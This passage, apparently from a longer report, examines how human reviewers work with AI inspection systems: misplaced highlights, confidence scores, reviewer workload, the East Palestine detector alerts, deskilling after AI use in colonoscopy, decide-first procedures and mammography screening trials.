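The group that saw both kinds of wrong frame did no better than the group that saw only misplaced ones, even though it saw half as many of those. Huegli and colleagues suggest that when every wrong frame was misplaced, screeners learned to treat a wrong frame as a sign that something else was in the bag. This is harder to learn when wrong frames also appear on harmless bags, as they do in real use.

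The effect was larger in an earlier experiment that Huegli and colleagues cite. Students searched gray X-ray images for knives and missed most of them when the cue was in the wrong place.

### When does a highlight help?

Separating correct flags (h_flag) from the model's misses (h_pass), as in the earlier formula for escapes, makes these results easier to reconcile. The published figures allow an estimate of how often reviewers upheld correct flags and how often they caught misses. The chocolate results in the next table combine well-placed and misplaced boxes.

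| Experiment | h_flag without highlight | h_flag with highlight | h_pass without highlight | h_pass with highlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards | about 82% | about 93% | at least 66% | at least 92% |
| Chocolate, six fault types | 81% | 91% | 77% | 74% |
| Chocolate, fractures only | 68% | 89% | 57% | 49% |

In all three experiments, people upheld 10 to 21 percentage points more of the model's correct flags when they had a highlight, but they did not clearly catch more of its misses. The circuit-board model missed only two boards, too few to conclude much from. In the chocolate experiments, h_pass fell slightly, though not significantly. The lack of improvement there is unsurprising, because the simulated model showed no box on a mould it had passed. A heatmap may help people catch more misses if the screen shows it on every item, since a suspicious patch might be visible even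 when the overall score is just good enough to pass.

In the earlier example of a factory with 475 correct flags, reviewers with an h_flag of 82% would wrongly clear about 85 defective parts, compared with about 33 at 93%. A good highlight could therefore prevent many escapes if the factory already has people reviewing its flags.

Misplaced highlights would have to be very common to cancel the average benefit. In the fracture experiment, a well-placed box lowered the error rate by 30.8 points and a misplaced one raised it by 24.8. If a share m of the highlights on correctly flagged items is misplaced, the highlights reduce errors on these items when

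(1 − m) × 30.8 > m × 24.8

This holds until about 55% of the highlights are misplaced, compared with 18% in the experiment. The calculation assumes that people would react to each highlight in the same way however often the highlights were wrong, which is doubtful, and that all faults matter equally. If the misplaced highlights are mostly on one rare and dangerous kind of crack, a lower average error rate gives little reassurance.

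When faults are harder to see, well-placed highlights help more and misplaced ones do more harm. In the first chocolate experiment, people overlooked 45% of fractures but only about 4% of bubbles and nuts, so a box could hardly help with the latter. When every fault was a fracture, a well-placed box helped about twice as much as in the mixed version, and a misplaced one did more than twice as much harm. Müller and colleagues also cite mammography research in which marks on the image helped weaker readers and made strong readers worse. A factory that tests its highlights only on new staff could miss the harm to its stronger inspectors.

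More conspicuous highlights involve a similar trade-off. In a 1993 study of radiological images, people found more tumors inside a complete circle than inside a dashed circle or between two bars, but they found fewer outside it.

Even a perfectly placed highlight is of limited use if the reviewer cannot recognize what it marks, as with the well-hidden bombs in the 2022 airport experiment.

A supplier's accuracy figures measure only whether the verdict on each item is correct, so they will not show misplaced highlights. Senoner and colleagues do not report how often their heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of a board. A factory can check its own model by counting how many highlights cover the defect in a batch of correctly flagged parts.

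### Does it help to show how sure the model is?

The Siemens experiment can't show whether scores help reviewers, because every worker saw the score. The most detailed comparison comes from fact-checking, which isn't inspection but also involves people reviewing a machine's verdicts. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had people judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by a chatbot. An AI fact-checker had already judged the same sentences, and its confidence was fairly well calibrated.

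The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, which a routing rule would send to a person. The AI was right on only 60.5% of them. The researchers divided participants into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows the accuracy of three of the groups.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
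|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% (calculated) |

The evidence on its own helped people when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and the verdict helped more when the AI was right, but also led people to accept many of its mistakes. Overall, only the evidence on its own produced a significant improvement, from 67.3% to 73.3%.

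People who saw only a verdict and a confidence score also over-relied on the AI. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, and the estimated effect corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 53% instead of 61.5%. The screen showed that the AI's confidence was low, but this evidently did not stop many of them from accepting the verdict.

It is less certain that the confidence score itself caused the problem. The verdict alone had no statistically significant effect, but some displays without a significant effect came close to one, and Jain and colleagues report no direct comparison between the verdict with and without the score. Adding the score to the fullest display did not increase over-reliance. The experiment supports the more cautious conclusion that a verdict becomes more persuasive when something else on the screen seems to support it.

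The researchers also offered some participants a bonus equal to an hour's pay if at least 80% of their answers were correct, but this did not reduce over-reliance. Practice had a larger effect. In a later round with the same pool of people, accuracy without help on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer significantly improved accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, and the fullest display, with verdict and confidence, made people less accurate than having no help. A screen that helps new reviewers may therefore make them less accurate once they are good at the job.

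In a factory, the closest equivalent of bare evidence might be an enlarged view of part of the item next to the same area of a good one, without a verdict. This is a guess, because these experiments did not test it and checking a quotation is different from judging a scratch.

### Showing two possible answers

In a follow-up study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried a different display for doubtful cases. It showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation but no confidence score. The wafer system described earlier does something similar when it cannot distinguish between two kinds of defect. However, the study's questions were about general knowledge, long texts and attempts at deception, and the participants were not experts.

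On 122 questions where the AI's confidence was low, people were right 28.4% of the time without help and 38.3% with the two answers. The AI alone was right 37.7% of the time, so people with help scored higher by the equivalent of less than one question.

Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by a non-significant 5.3 points on those it had answered wrongly. People also tended to choose the first suggestion even when the second was right. If a wafer screen lists "scratch" above "crack", the order may influence the reviewer as much as the image does.

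Leaving out the confidence score therefore did not make people good at catching the AI's errors. That result cannot show whether a score would have helped or hurt, because no group saw the two answers with a score.

### Do people use a calibrated score differently?

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested whether people make better use of a score when it is calibrated, so that predictions scored at 90% are right nine times out of ten. They used two everyday decisions. In one, 150 people saw a forecast of the chance of rain and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers and saw the chance that a borrower would repay. Each person made 20 decisions and learned the outcome after each one.

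Calibration cut the expected calibration error from about 9 percentage points to less than 1 for rain predictions, and from about 6 to less than 1 for loan predictions. But people's decisions followed the calibrated scores about as closely as the uncalibrated ones, and they reported no more trust in the system.

A second correction did change their decisions. It comes from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose under risk. According to the theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The usual formula for the probability a person perceives is

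w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

where p is the probability on the screen and γ measures the distortion. With the value that Nizri and colleagues used, 0.71, people treat 90% as if it were about 79%, 99% as about 95%, and 5% as about 11%. The researchers reversed the distortion, so that an event with a 79% chance appeared on the screen as 90%. People's decisions then followed the scores significantly more closely than with calibration alone. Reported trust still did not change.

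This result is mixed for inspection. Nizri and colleagues measured how closely people followed the score, not how often they decided correctly. Following the score more closely improves decisions only when it is more reliable than the reviewer's own judgment. The corrected score is also no longer calibrated, so a factory that displayed it would still need the original to set thresholds and check the model.

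The study also differs from inspection because participants in the rain study had only the forecast, while a reviewer can also look at the part. Nizri and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which confidence scores helped people adjust their trust to the model's reliability but did not improve the decisions people and the model made together. One factor in that result was whether the person knew enough that the model did not.

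### Acting on the score instead of displaying it

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 students visual puzzles in which they had to work out the missing picture in a pattern. Students without AI were right 24.6% of the time, while those who saw an AI's answer were right 53.5% to 60.5% of the time. Adding a heatmap, a written explanation or the probability of each answer made no significant difference to their accuracy.

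The heatmaps here showed which parts of the pictures had affected the AI's answer. People can check a highlight on a missing component by looking at it, but they couldn't check these heatmaps that way because the answer depended on a rule linking all the pictures. That may be why the heatmaps helped less than at Siemens, although with only 20 students in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

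Seeing the AI's probabilities may have helped people catch its mistakes. When the AI was wrong, students who saw probabilities found the right answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for students who read an explanation. However, the differences between the displays were not quite statistically significant. In another test, which used written logic questions, probabilities did not improve accuracy, and written explanations worked best. The AI in that test often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

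People's opinions of a display can be misleading too. In a smaller study of the same kind of puzzle, 27 students became more confident after seeing an explanation of the AI's answer, but no more accurate. Reviewers who say that a heatmap makes them surer of their decisions may likewise be no more accurate. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found both good and bad effects across 53 studies of explanations and displayed uncertainty in medicine.

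The probabilities would have been more useful if the system had acted on them. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the answers would have been if the system had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top choice was well ahead of the second, and kept the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The calculation was done afterwards on the same students' answers, so a new test might show a smaller gain.

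Jain and colleagues found a similar benefit. The AI alone was 87.7% accurate across all the sentences. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, and to 91.3% when those people also saw the AI's evidence. Here too, the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they tested it on. Xu and colleagues chose theirs using separate questions and gained only 0.4 points over the AI alone, partly because their AI was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

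## What goes wrong when review runs for months with few staff?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted an hour or two and gave each person one image at a time. A real review desk may run day and night, and several urgent alerts can arrive at once, so the person on duty may never look at an important one. Over months, reviewers may also get worse at finding defects without the machine's help.

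### The East Palestine derailment

When a railcar's wheel bearing fails, friction heats it until it seizes, and the axle can then break and derail the car. US railways place hot-bearing detectors beside the track, where infrared sensors measure the temperature of passing bearings. A healthy bearing is usually 20 to 25°F warmer than the air.

On February 3, 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train with 149 cars was crossing Ohio with a failing bearing on its 23rd car. The accident report by the Federal Railroad Administration, the US rail safety regulator, lists the bearing's temperature readings from the last 11 detectors the train passed. The first nine ranged from 21 to 44°F above air temperature. The ninth, at Sebring, was lower than five of the earlier ones, so there was no warming trend to notice yet.

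| Time | Place | Bearing temperature above air | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:47 pm | Sebring | 38°F | No alert |
| 8:13 pm | Salem | 103°F | Non-critical alert to a remote desk |
| 8:46 pm | New Waterford | No detector | A security camera filmed the bearing glowing |
| 8:52 pm | East Palestine | 253°F | Critical alarm to the crew and the desk |
| 8:54 pm | East Palestine | – | The train derailed |

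The engineer was already slowing for a red signal when the alarm sounded, but 38 cars left the track. Three tank cars of hazardous materials broke open and a fire started. An evacuation affected about 2,100 residents for five days.

The critical alarm went straight to the crew by radio, but non-critical alerts went only to the desk. One analyst, working from home on a 12-hour shift, monitored the detectors for the entire railway. When the Salem alert arrived, the analyst was dealing with critical alerts on three other trains. "Honestly I didn't see it when it first came in," the analyst told investigators, according to *Norfolk Southern worker says he was simultaneously managing other trains*, a report by the Ohio television station WFMJ.

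### Sensor, threshold, rule and staffing

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2024), which investigates US transport accidents, concluded that seeing the alert immediately would not have prevented the derailment, and it did not blame the accident on an overworked analyst. Company procedures required only continued monitoring, and the next detector was 19 miles away. By the time the train reached it, the bearing was about to break.

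The Federal Railroad Administration describes the procedure differently, saying the analyst also had to talk to the crew and email the operations center, but had no deadline and was not required to stop the train. An early call might still have led the crew to check the bearing, so the regulator lists the desk's procedures and staffing as possible contributing factors.

Four things went wrong, and fixing only one of them might not have been enough.

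| | What went wrong | Would fixing it alone have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | It measured 103°F at the bearing's inner edge while a camera showed the bearing on fire | Possibly, if a truer reading had been high enough to alert the crew at Salem |
| Threshold | A rise of 65°F between two detectors counted as non-critical | Probably, if the crew had received an alarm at 103°F, but more healthy trains would have stopped too |
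| Rule | The alert did not require anyone to stop the train | Only if somebody had noticed the alert |
| Staffing | One analyst was busy with three other trains | Probably not, unless a second analyst had done more than the rules required |

The NTSB also investigated two derailments from later that year in which other parts of the process failed. In New Castle, Pennsylvania, a detector measured a bearing at 253°F, but maintenance staff had put two of its components back in the wrong positions. The desk received no alert, and for an unknown reason the radio alarm did not reach the crew either. Near Elliston, Virginia, the alarm worked, and the crew stopped and confirmed the bearing was hot. A dispatcher then authorized them to move the train about 13 miles to a siding, and it derailed on the way.

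The East Palestine case is only a partial guide to automated inspection with a learned model. The detectors compared temperatures with fixed thresholds, and the analyst neither overruled a correct verdict nor accepted a wrong one. The case is also a poor example of complacency, because by Moray and Inagaki's standard, an analyst with three critical alerts open has good reason to leave a non-critical one for later.

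The ranking of alerts does carry over. The system gave the Salem alert a low priority because of a misleading reading, and the analyst worked on the higher-priority alerts first. A cracked part with a misleadingly good score can similarly go unexamined.

### What has changed since?

The NTSB asked the regulator to research how well bearing detectors work, then set minimum standards for thresholds and the distance between detectors. It also asked for rules on maintenance and on how railways must respond to alerts. In January 2025 the regulator replied that a working group was collecting best practices as a first step. The regulator had already advised railways to assign enough staff to monitor detector data, but none of the NTSB's ten recommendations to it sets a staffing level. The NTSB still listed the research recommendation as open in February 2025.

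According to the Senate Commerce Committee's bill summary, *The Railway Safety Act of 2026* (2026), federal rules still did not require railways to use these detectors. The bill would require one every 15 miles on average and let the government make railways stop trains after a warning. An average may not be strict enough, because the last three detectors before the derailment were already about 15 miles apart on average, but the gap that mattered was 19 miles. The NTSB had asked for a maximum distance between detectors instead.

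Railways have made some changes themselves. AAR's *Freight Rail Safety Actions Since East Palestine* (2026), a fact sheet from the industry's trade association, describes a lower temperature threshold for taking a car out of service, 170°F instead of 200°F, if the bearing is confirmed to be hotter than others. The reading at Salem would still have been far below that threshold. The six largest railways now also share an algorithm for detecting bearings that are heating up. This addresses the Salem problem more directly, but Norfolk Southern's own system had already detected the jump in temperature, so the benefit will depend on what people do with the alerts.

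Norfolk Southern has added 187 detectors, which reduced the average spacing on its core network to about 12 miles, Railway PRO reports. If the bearing had heated at a steady rate after Salem, a detector 12 miles further on would have measured about 197°F. That is just below the old threshold for a critical alarm and well above 170°F, so closer spacing and a lower threshold would have worked better together than either would have alone. However, a failing bearing may not heat at a steady rate, and the real reading could have been lower.

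More detectors and lower thresholds can also send more alerts to the desk. By June 2024 the railway had two people on duty and was trying to have three, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rail company botched decision to blow open vinyl chloride cars in Ohio* (2024).

### How much time does each alert get?

A reviewer's load is the share of working time that the alerts take up:

load = (alerts per hour × seconds per alert) / (3,600 × number of reviewers)

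WFMJ's *NTSB Hearing Day 2 Update* (2023) reports that an analyst at the Norfolk Southern desk received about 300 alerts in a 12-hour shift, or about 25 an hour. The analyst could dismiss some of them, but on some nights five or six trains needed follow-up.

If six follow-ups take 30 minutes each and the other 294 alerts take one minute each, the work takes 474 minutes, or 66% of the shift. That leaves one analyst four hours to spare in total. But if three of the follow-ups come at the same time, they take 90 minutes, and about 37 other alerts arrive before the analyst has finished. At Salem there were only 39 minutes between the alert and the next detector, and alerts took a few minutes to appear at the desk.

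The analyst would also have had little rest in the four spare hours. The Los Angeles Times reports that the analyst had no formal meal or bathroom breaks and would run to get lunch and hurry back. The desk's supervisor had repeatedly asked for more staff, according to WYSO (2023), an Ohio public radio station.

The same calculation works for a factory that has one person review flags from several sites. With the model from the earlier example, a site that inspects 2,400 parts an hour sends about 60 flags an hour. Suppose each flag takes 15 seconds to review. The last column uses a standard formula from queueing theory, average wait = time per flag × load / (1 − load), which assumes that flags arrive at random and that some take much longer than others.

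| Sites | Flags per hour | Time available per flag | Load | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 seconds | 25% | 5 seconds |
| 2 | 120 | 30 seconds | 50% | 15 seconds |
| 3 | 180 | 20 seconds | 75% | 45 seconds |
| 4 | 240 | 15 seconds | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 6 | 360 | 10 seconds | 150% | Keeps growing |

The third site triples the wait, even though the reviewer still appears to have a quarter of their time free. A ten-minute break every hour would use most of that free time, leaving less than 17 seconds per flag.

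With four or more sites, the factory has to slow the line, let flagged parts pile up or accept shorter checks. Shorter checks are the easiest to overlook because production continues. In Rieger and colleagues' baggage experiment, people missed more weapons when they had 5 seconds per image instead of 10. If rushing caused reviewers at six sites to uphold 80% of correct flags instead of 90%, about seven more defective parts would escape every hour.

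A manager who plans for the average flag rate can also have too few reviewers when the images change. Suppose a lamp ages at one site and the model's false-alarm rate there rises from 2% to 10%. That site alone now sends about 250 flags an hour, but one reviewer spending 15 seconds on each can handle only 240. The reviewer has the least time per flag when the model is making the most mistakes, and the extra false alarms may also bring on the cry-wolf effect. A station that has gone from three operators to one, as Silverline's did, has less spare capacity to handle the increase.

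A second reviewer helps more if both work from the same queue. With four sites and two reviewers, the average wait is 15 seconds if each reviewer handles two sites, but 5 seconds if each flag goes to whoever is free. Sharing the queue doesn't reduce the total amount of work, so it can't fix an overload that lasts all day.

### Reviewing photographs of passing trains

Railways are now using cameras alongside their temperature sensors. The AAR fact sheet describes inspection portals that photograph railcars from all sides as trains pass at normal speed. The cameras take thousands of images of each car, and algorithms flag possible defects for "rapid expert review". These portals are much closer to factory inspection than hot-bearing detectors are, because the expert can judge from the image whether the flag is right.

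The human workload depends almost entirely on how often the algorithms flag an image. At 2,000 images per car, a train as long as the one at East Palestine would produce 298,000 images. If the software flagged one image in 10,000 and each flag took 30 seconds to review, an expert would need about 15 minutes for the whole train. At one flag in 1,000, the review would take two and a half hours, and by then the train could be far away. AAR gives no figures for flag rates, review times or the number of experts on duty, so we can't tell from its account whether the review is as rapid as the railways intend.

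Cameras could catch some faults that a temperature sensor underestimates. A security camera at Salem filmed fire and sparks coming from the bearing at about the time the detector measured 103°F, but Norfolk Southern did not own the camera or have access to the footage. A portal there might have flagged the flames, but someone would still have needed to see the flag within 39 minutes and have the authority to stop the train.

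### Losing the skill to find defects

Reviewers may lose skill over time even at a well-staffed desk, because the model flags most of the defects they would otherwise have to find themselves. In the earlier example of 100,000 parts with 500 defects, an unaided inspector who catches 80% of defects finds 400. With the model running, only 25 defects arrive without a flag. A reviewer who checks every part and still catches 80% of these finds 20, so they get one-twentieth of the practice in finding defects unprompted. Someone who reviews only flags gets none. Both still see hundreds of flagged defects, so their ability to judge a marked spot may hold up better than their ability to search.

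Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss among doctors who use a camera to search the bowel for polyps. Four centers in Poland introduced AI that detects polyps at the end of 2021. After that, colonoscopies were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, according to The Hospitalist. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. All 19 doctors were experienced, according to *AI use in colonoscopy may reduce clinician skills* (Becker's ASC).

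Before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. HMP Global Learning Network reports a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The true effect could therefore be slight or very serious.

The study's design does not rule out other explanations. Random assignment began only after the AI arrived, so it does not make the "before" and "after" patients comparable. The study also did not include centers without AI, which would have shown whether detection fell there too. Older patients and men are more likely to have adenomas, but the researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found lower odds of detection after AI exposure (odds ratio 0.69). That ratio would lower the original 28.4% detection rate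 to about 21.5%, so differences in age and sex do not seem to explain the fall. A change in workload or in patients' other risk factors could still explain it.

Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have searched less carefully because they had got used to having help. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI can make doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it, according to Scientific American. That would be closer to complacency that persists without the AI, and it might be quicker to reverse than a loss of skill. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, says that more studies are needed to confirm the effect and that there is no established remedy.

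The size of the effect could be quite different in a factory. Doctors found adenomas in about a quarter of colonoscopies, while an inspector may see one defect in 200 parts and so have far less practice to begin with. But recognizing a dent may be easier to relearn than searching a bowel with a moving camera.

The loss would matter most when the model is out of service and people inspect alone. If an inspector's unaided detection rate fell from 80% to 63%, the same proportional drop as in the Polish centers, escapes among 100,000 parts would rise from 100 to about 185. A factory that counts on its reviewers as a backup may be relying on a detection rate it measured before it installed the model.

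## Which working procedures keep review effective?

A factory can counter some of these problems by changing when reviewers see the model's verdict, how many people look at each item, how long they work at the screen and what they may do when they find a defect. Researchers have tested double reading and deciding before seeing the verdict with practicing specialists, but the case for letting reviewers stop the line rests on argument and accident reports.

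### Deciding before the verdict appears

The screen can hide the model's verdict, score and highlights until the reviewer has pressed accept or reject. It then shows the verdict, and the reviewer can change their answer. This is meant to prevent automation bias, since reviewers can't adopt a verdict they haven't seen. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt a quick, habitual decision and make the person think about the case.

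Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these steps on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked the right one 75% of the time. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The last row of the table is a rough calculation from the published averages.

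| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | With a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right answer when the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

The forcing steps made people follow fewer wrong suggestions, but overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because people also followed fewer correct ones. When the AI was wrong, people using these steps still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three steps did not differ significantly, so the results don't favor deciding first over a 30-second wait, although the wait adds 30 seconds.

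Later tests suggest that the effect depends on the details of the procedure. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), asking people to reflect on their own confidence made no significant difference to how they used the AI's advice. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), some people decided first and then read an argument that the AI's choice was better than theirs. They followed wrong advice about as often as people who got an ordinary explanation without deciding first. The researchers suspect that the argument was persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of deciding first.

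Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022, *Who Goes First?*) had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, those who decided first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). With so few participants, these differences are uncertain. If they are real, deciding first slightly lowered accuracy overall, because the AI was right on 94% of findings.

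Deciding first did not measurably slow the radiologists down. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, though individuals varied so much that a moderate delay could have gone undetected.

A more serious problem is that the radiologists who decided first revised only about 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the AI disagreed. Suppose reviewers in the example factory look at the 475 defective parts that the model flags, catch 80% of them unaided, and change their minds on 5% of the rest after seeing the flag. They would clear about 90 defective parts, compared with 47.5 if they upheld 90% of correct flags. If reviewers decide first, the factory therefore needs a rule for disagreements, such as sending the part to someone else.

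### An unmarked image first, and a late alert

German breast-screening centers use a version of this procedure. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women, 260,739 of whom had their images read by at least one radiologist using AI-supported software. Radiologists first read the images without marks. If they judged an examination unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software marked the suspicious area and showed an alert, which they had to accept or reject.

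Radiologists saw this alert in 2,233 examinations, fewer than 1%. They accepted 1,077 of the alerts (48%), and 204 of the women in those examinations turned out to have cancer. That was only about 9% of all the alerts, but 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group. Airport screeners accepted only 28% of flags, even though the PPV was much higher at 30%. One likely reason is that accepting an alert committed the radiologist to very little, since the next step was a conference with colleagues. A factory could try letting reviewers answer a doubtful flag with "hold for a second look" instead of "scrap".

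The median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations with an alert and 30 seconds for ordinary ones. Because alerts were rare, the extra time added roughly half a second to the average examination.

Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, without recalling more women for further tests. They chose whether to use the software for each examination, so the groups were not random, although the researchers adjusted for this. The software also labelled some examinations as normal, and the study cannot separate the effect of that label from the effect of the alert.

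Looking again after the AI's marks appear may add more time when each image takes longer to read. In the lung scan studies combined in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, reading time rose by about 78 seconds per scan when the marks appeared after a first reading, and fell by about 11 seconds when they were shown from the start. Neither change was statistically significant.

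A picture of a good item is easy to add to the first look. It should mainly help reviewers who see a crack but mistake it for a harmless mark. The Siemens experiment could not measure this benefit, because every worker had a reference picture. Oppermann and colleagues suggest showing similar past cases, with the labels that the AI and human inspectors gave them, when the AI's prediction is uncertain. That idea is also untested, and the labels would give reviewers some of the advice that the unmarked image is meant to leave out.

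### Grading the alerts

An ordinary flag looks the same whether a part is likely or unlikely to be defective. In the example factory, under the bell-curve assumption used for the middle band, the highest-scoring flags cover 400 defective parts and about 213 good ones, a PPV of 65%. The remaining flags cover 75 defective parts and about 1,777 good ones, a PPV of 4%. Separate alerts for the two groups are meant to keep the cry-wolf effect from spreading to the highest-scoring flags.

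Every alert grade needs a required response and a deadline. Before the East Palestine derailment, the railway desk had graded alerts, but the lower grade did not oblige anyone to stop the train.

Reviewers can also be tempted to skip the check when the software assigns the lowest grade. In the German study, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled normal and found 0.13 cancers per 1,000. In the control group, where the label was hidden, radiologists found 0.23 per 1,000 among examinations the software had rated normal. Complacency could explain the difference, but both groups sent about 5% of such examinations to a conference, which suggests that the label did not make readers more lenient. The comparison rests on only 45 cancers, and radiologists may have used the AI viewer more often for easy cases.

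*Human-Centered Explainability for Industrial Inspection* proposes giving more detailed explanations when the model's prediction is uncertain or the hazard is greater. The paper presents two interface prototypes and outlines how to evaluate them.

### Two readers, or one reader with advice

In independent double reading, two people examine the same item without seeing each other's answer. This protects against lapses of attention, because two people are unlikely to lose focus on the same image. It helps less when the defect is hard to see in the image. Reading every part twice also doubles the review time.

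Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading of their mammograms or to AI-supported reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software in the AI group sent low- and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and gave the radiologists advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports the results.

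| | Two readers, no AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all cancers detected | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Reading workload fell by 44% in the trial, so one reader with advice can replace two on most items, at least when a second reader still sees the riskiest ones. The trial tested the sorting and the advice together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

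In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the time for a double reading from 21 to 13 seconds and helped radiologists correctly clear healthy women more often, but their cancer detection rate fell by 7%. The images contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does, so the size of these effects could differ in practice.

The model can also serve as one of the two readers. In a Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and an AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The radiologists did not see the AI's results, and an examination the AI rated risky enough went to a conference even if no radiologist had selected it. An equivalent factory rule would prevent a reviewer from releasing a flagged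 part alone.

People may try less hard when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. Bertović found no sign of it among inspectors who expected a colleague to repeat their work. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* cites earlier research that found no loafing when the partner was moderately reliable, and extra effort when the partner was poor. That paper's researchers expected loafing mainly when the second inspector could see the marks of a highly reliable first inspector. A reviewer who sees a good inspection model's highlights is in that position, which is another reason to hide the highlights at first.

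### Shorter sessions

Rotation moves reviewers from the screen to other work before their attention declines much. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of defects in the first half hour and 63% after that. Over two hours without a break, the reviewer averages 67%. If a half-hour away fully restores attention, reviewers who swap every half hour stay at 80%. Each two-minute handover takes up about 7% of the review time.

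This schedule is an illustration. The best interval for a factory could be longer, especially if images stay on the screen until the reviewer answers. The 1993 flight simulation suggests that reviewers should do their other duties between review sessions rather than during them. An operator who works a station alone, as in the new cell at Silverline, has nobody to swap with.

Inspectors could do some of the sessions without the model to keep up their skill at searching for defects. Ordinary production gives little practice because, at 10 seconds per part and a prevalence of 0.5%, an hour of unaided inspection contains about two defects. The factory would need a prepared set of parts with many more defects.

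### Practice on the model's own mistakes

Training can teach reviewers what the model tends to miss and how to recognize it. A trainer could collect the model's past misses, false alarms and misplaced highlights, mix them with correct verdicts, and show trainees the correct answer after each response. At 15 seconds each, 200 images take 50 minutes. The factory would have to renew the set whenever it updates the model, because the new version may make different mistakes.

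General training about AI does not seem to be enough. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice still misled doctors trained in AI literacy, though this is a single study. A warning about the aid's weakness did not help the students in Chavaillaz's study either. Practice on real examples might work better because it trains recognition as well as caution, but this is a hypothesis.

### Authority to stop the line

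A reviewer who finds a cracked part needs the authority to hold the batch or stop production, as well as reject the part, because if a worn tool caused the crack, more cracked parts may already be downstream. In the earlier example of an afternoon with 20 missed defects in 1,000 parts, rechecking the other 999 takes about 2.8 hours at 10 seconds each, and a reviewer who spots half of such defects finds nine or ten more.

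In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) list what people need before they can intervene: permission, skill, willingness, an understanding of the situation, and an action that is practical at that moment. They warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. They also warn about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of the AI's output. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of parts shipped loses money with every stop, even if the written rules allow stopping.

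False stops are expensive. A line that inspects 2,400 parts an hour loses 400 parts of output in a ten-minute stop. A factory can reduce these losses by letting any reviewer hold a batch immediately and reserving a full stop for repeated or dangerous defects. It also has to decide who may restart the line, since the train near Elliston derailed after a dispatcher let it continue.

### Which recommendations have been tested?

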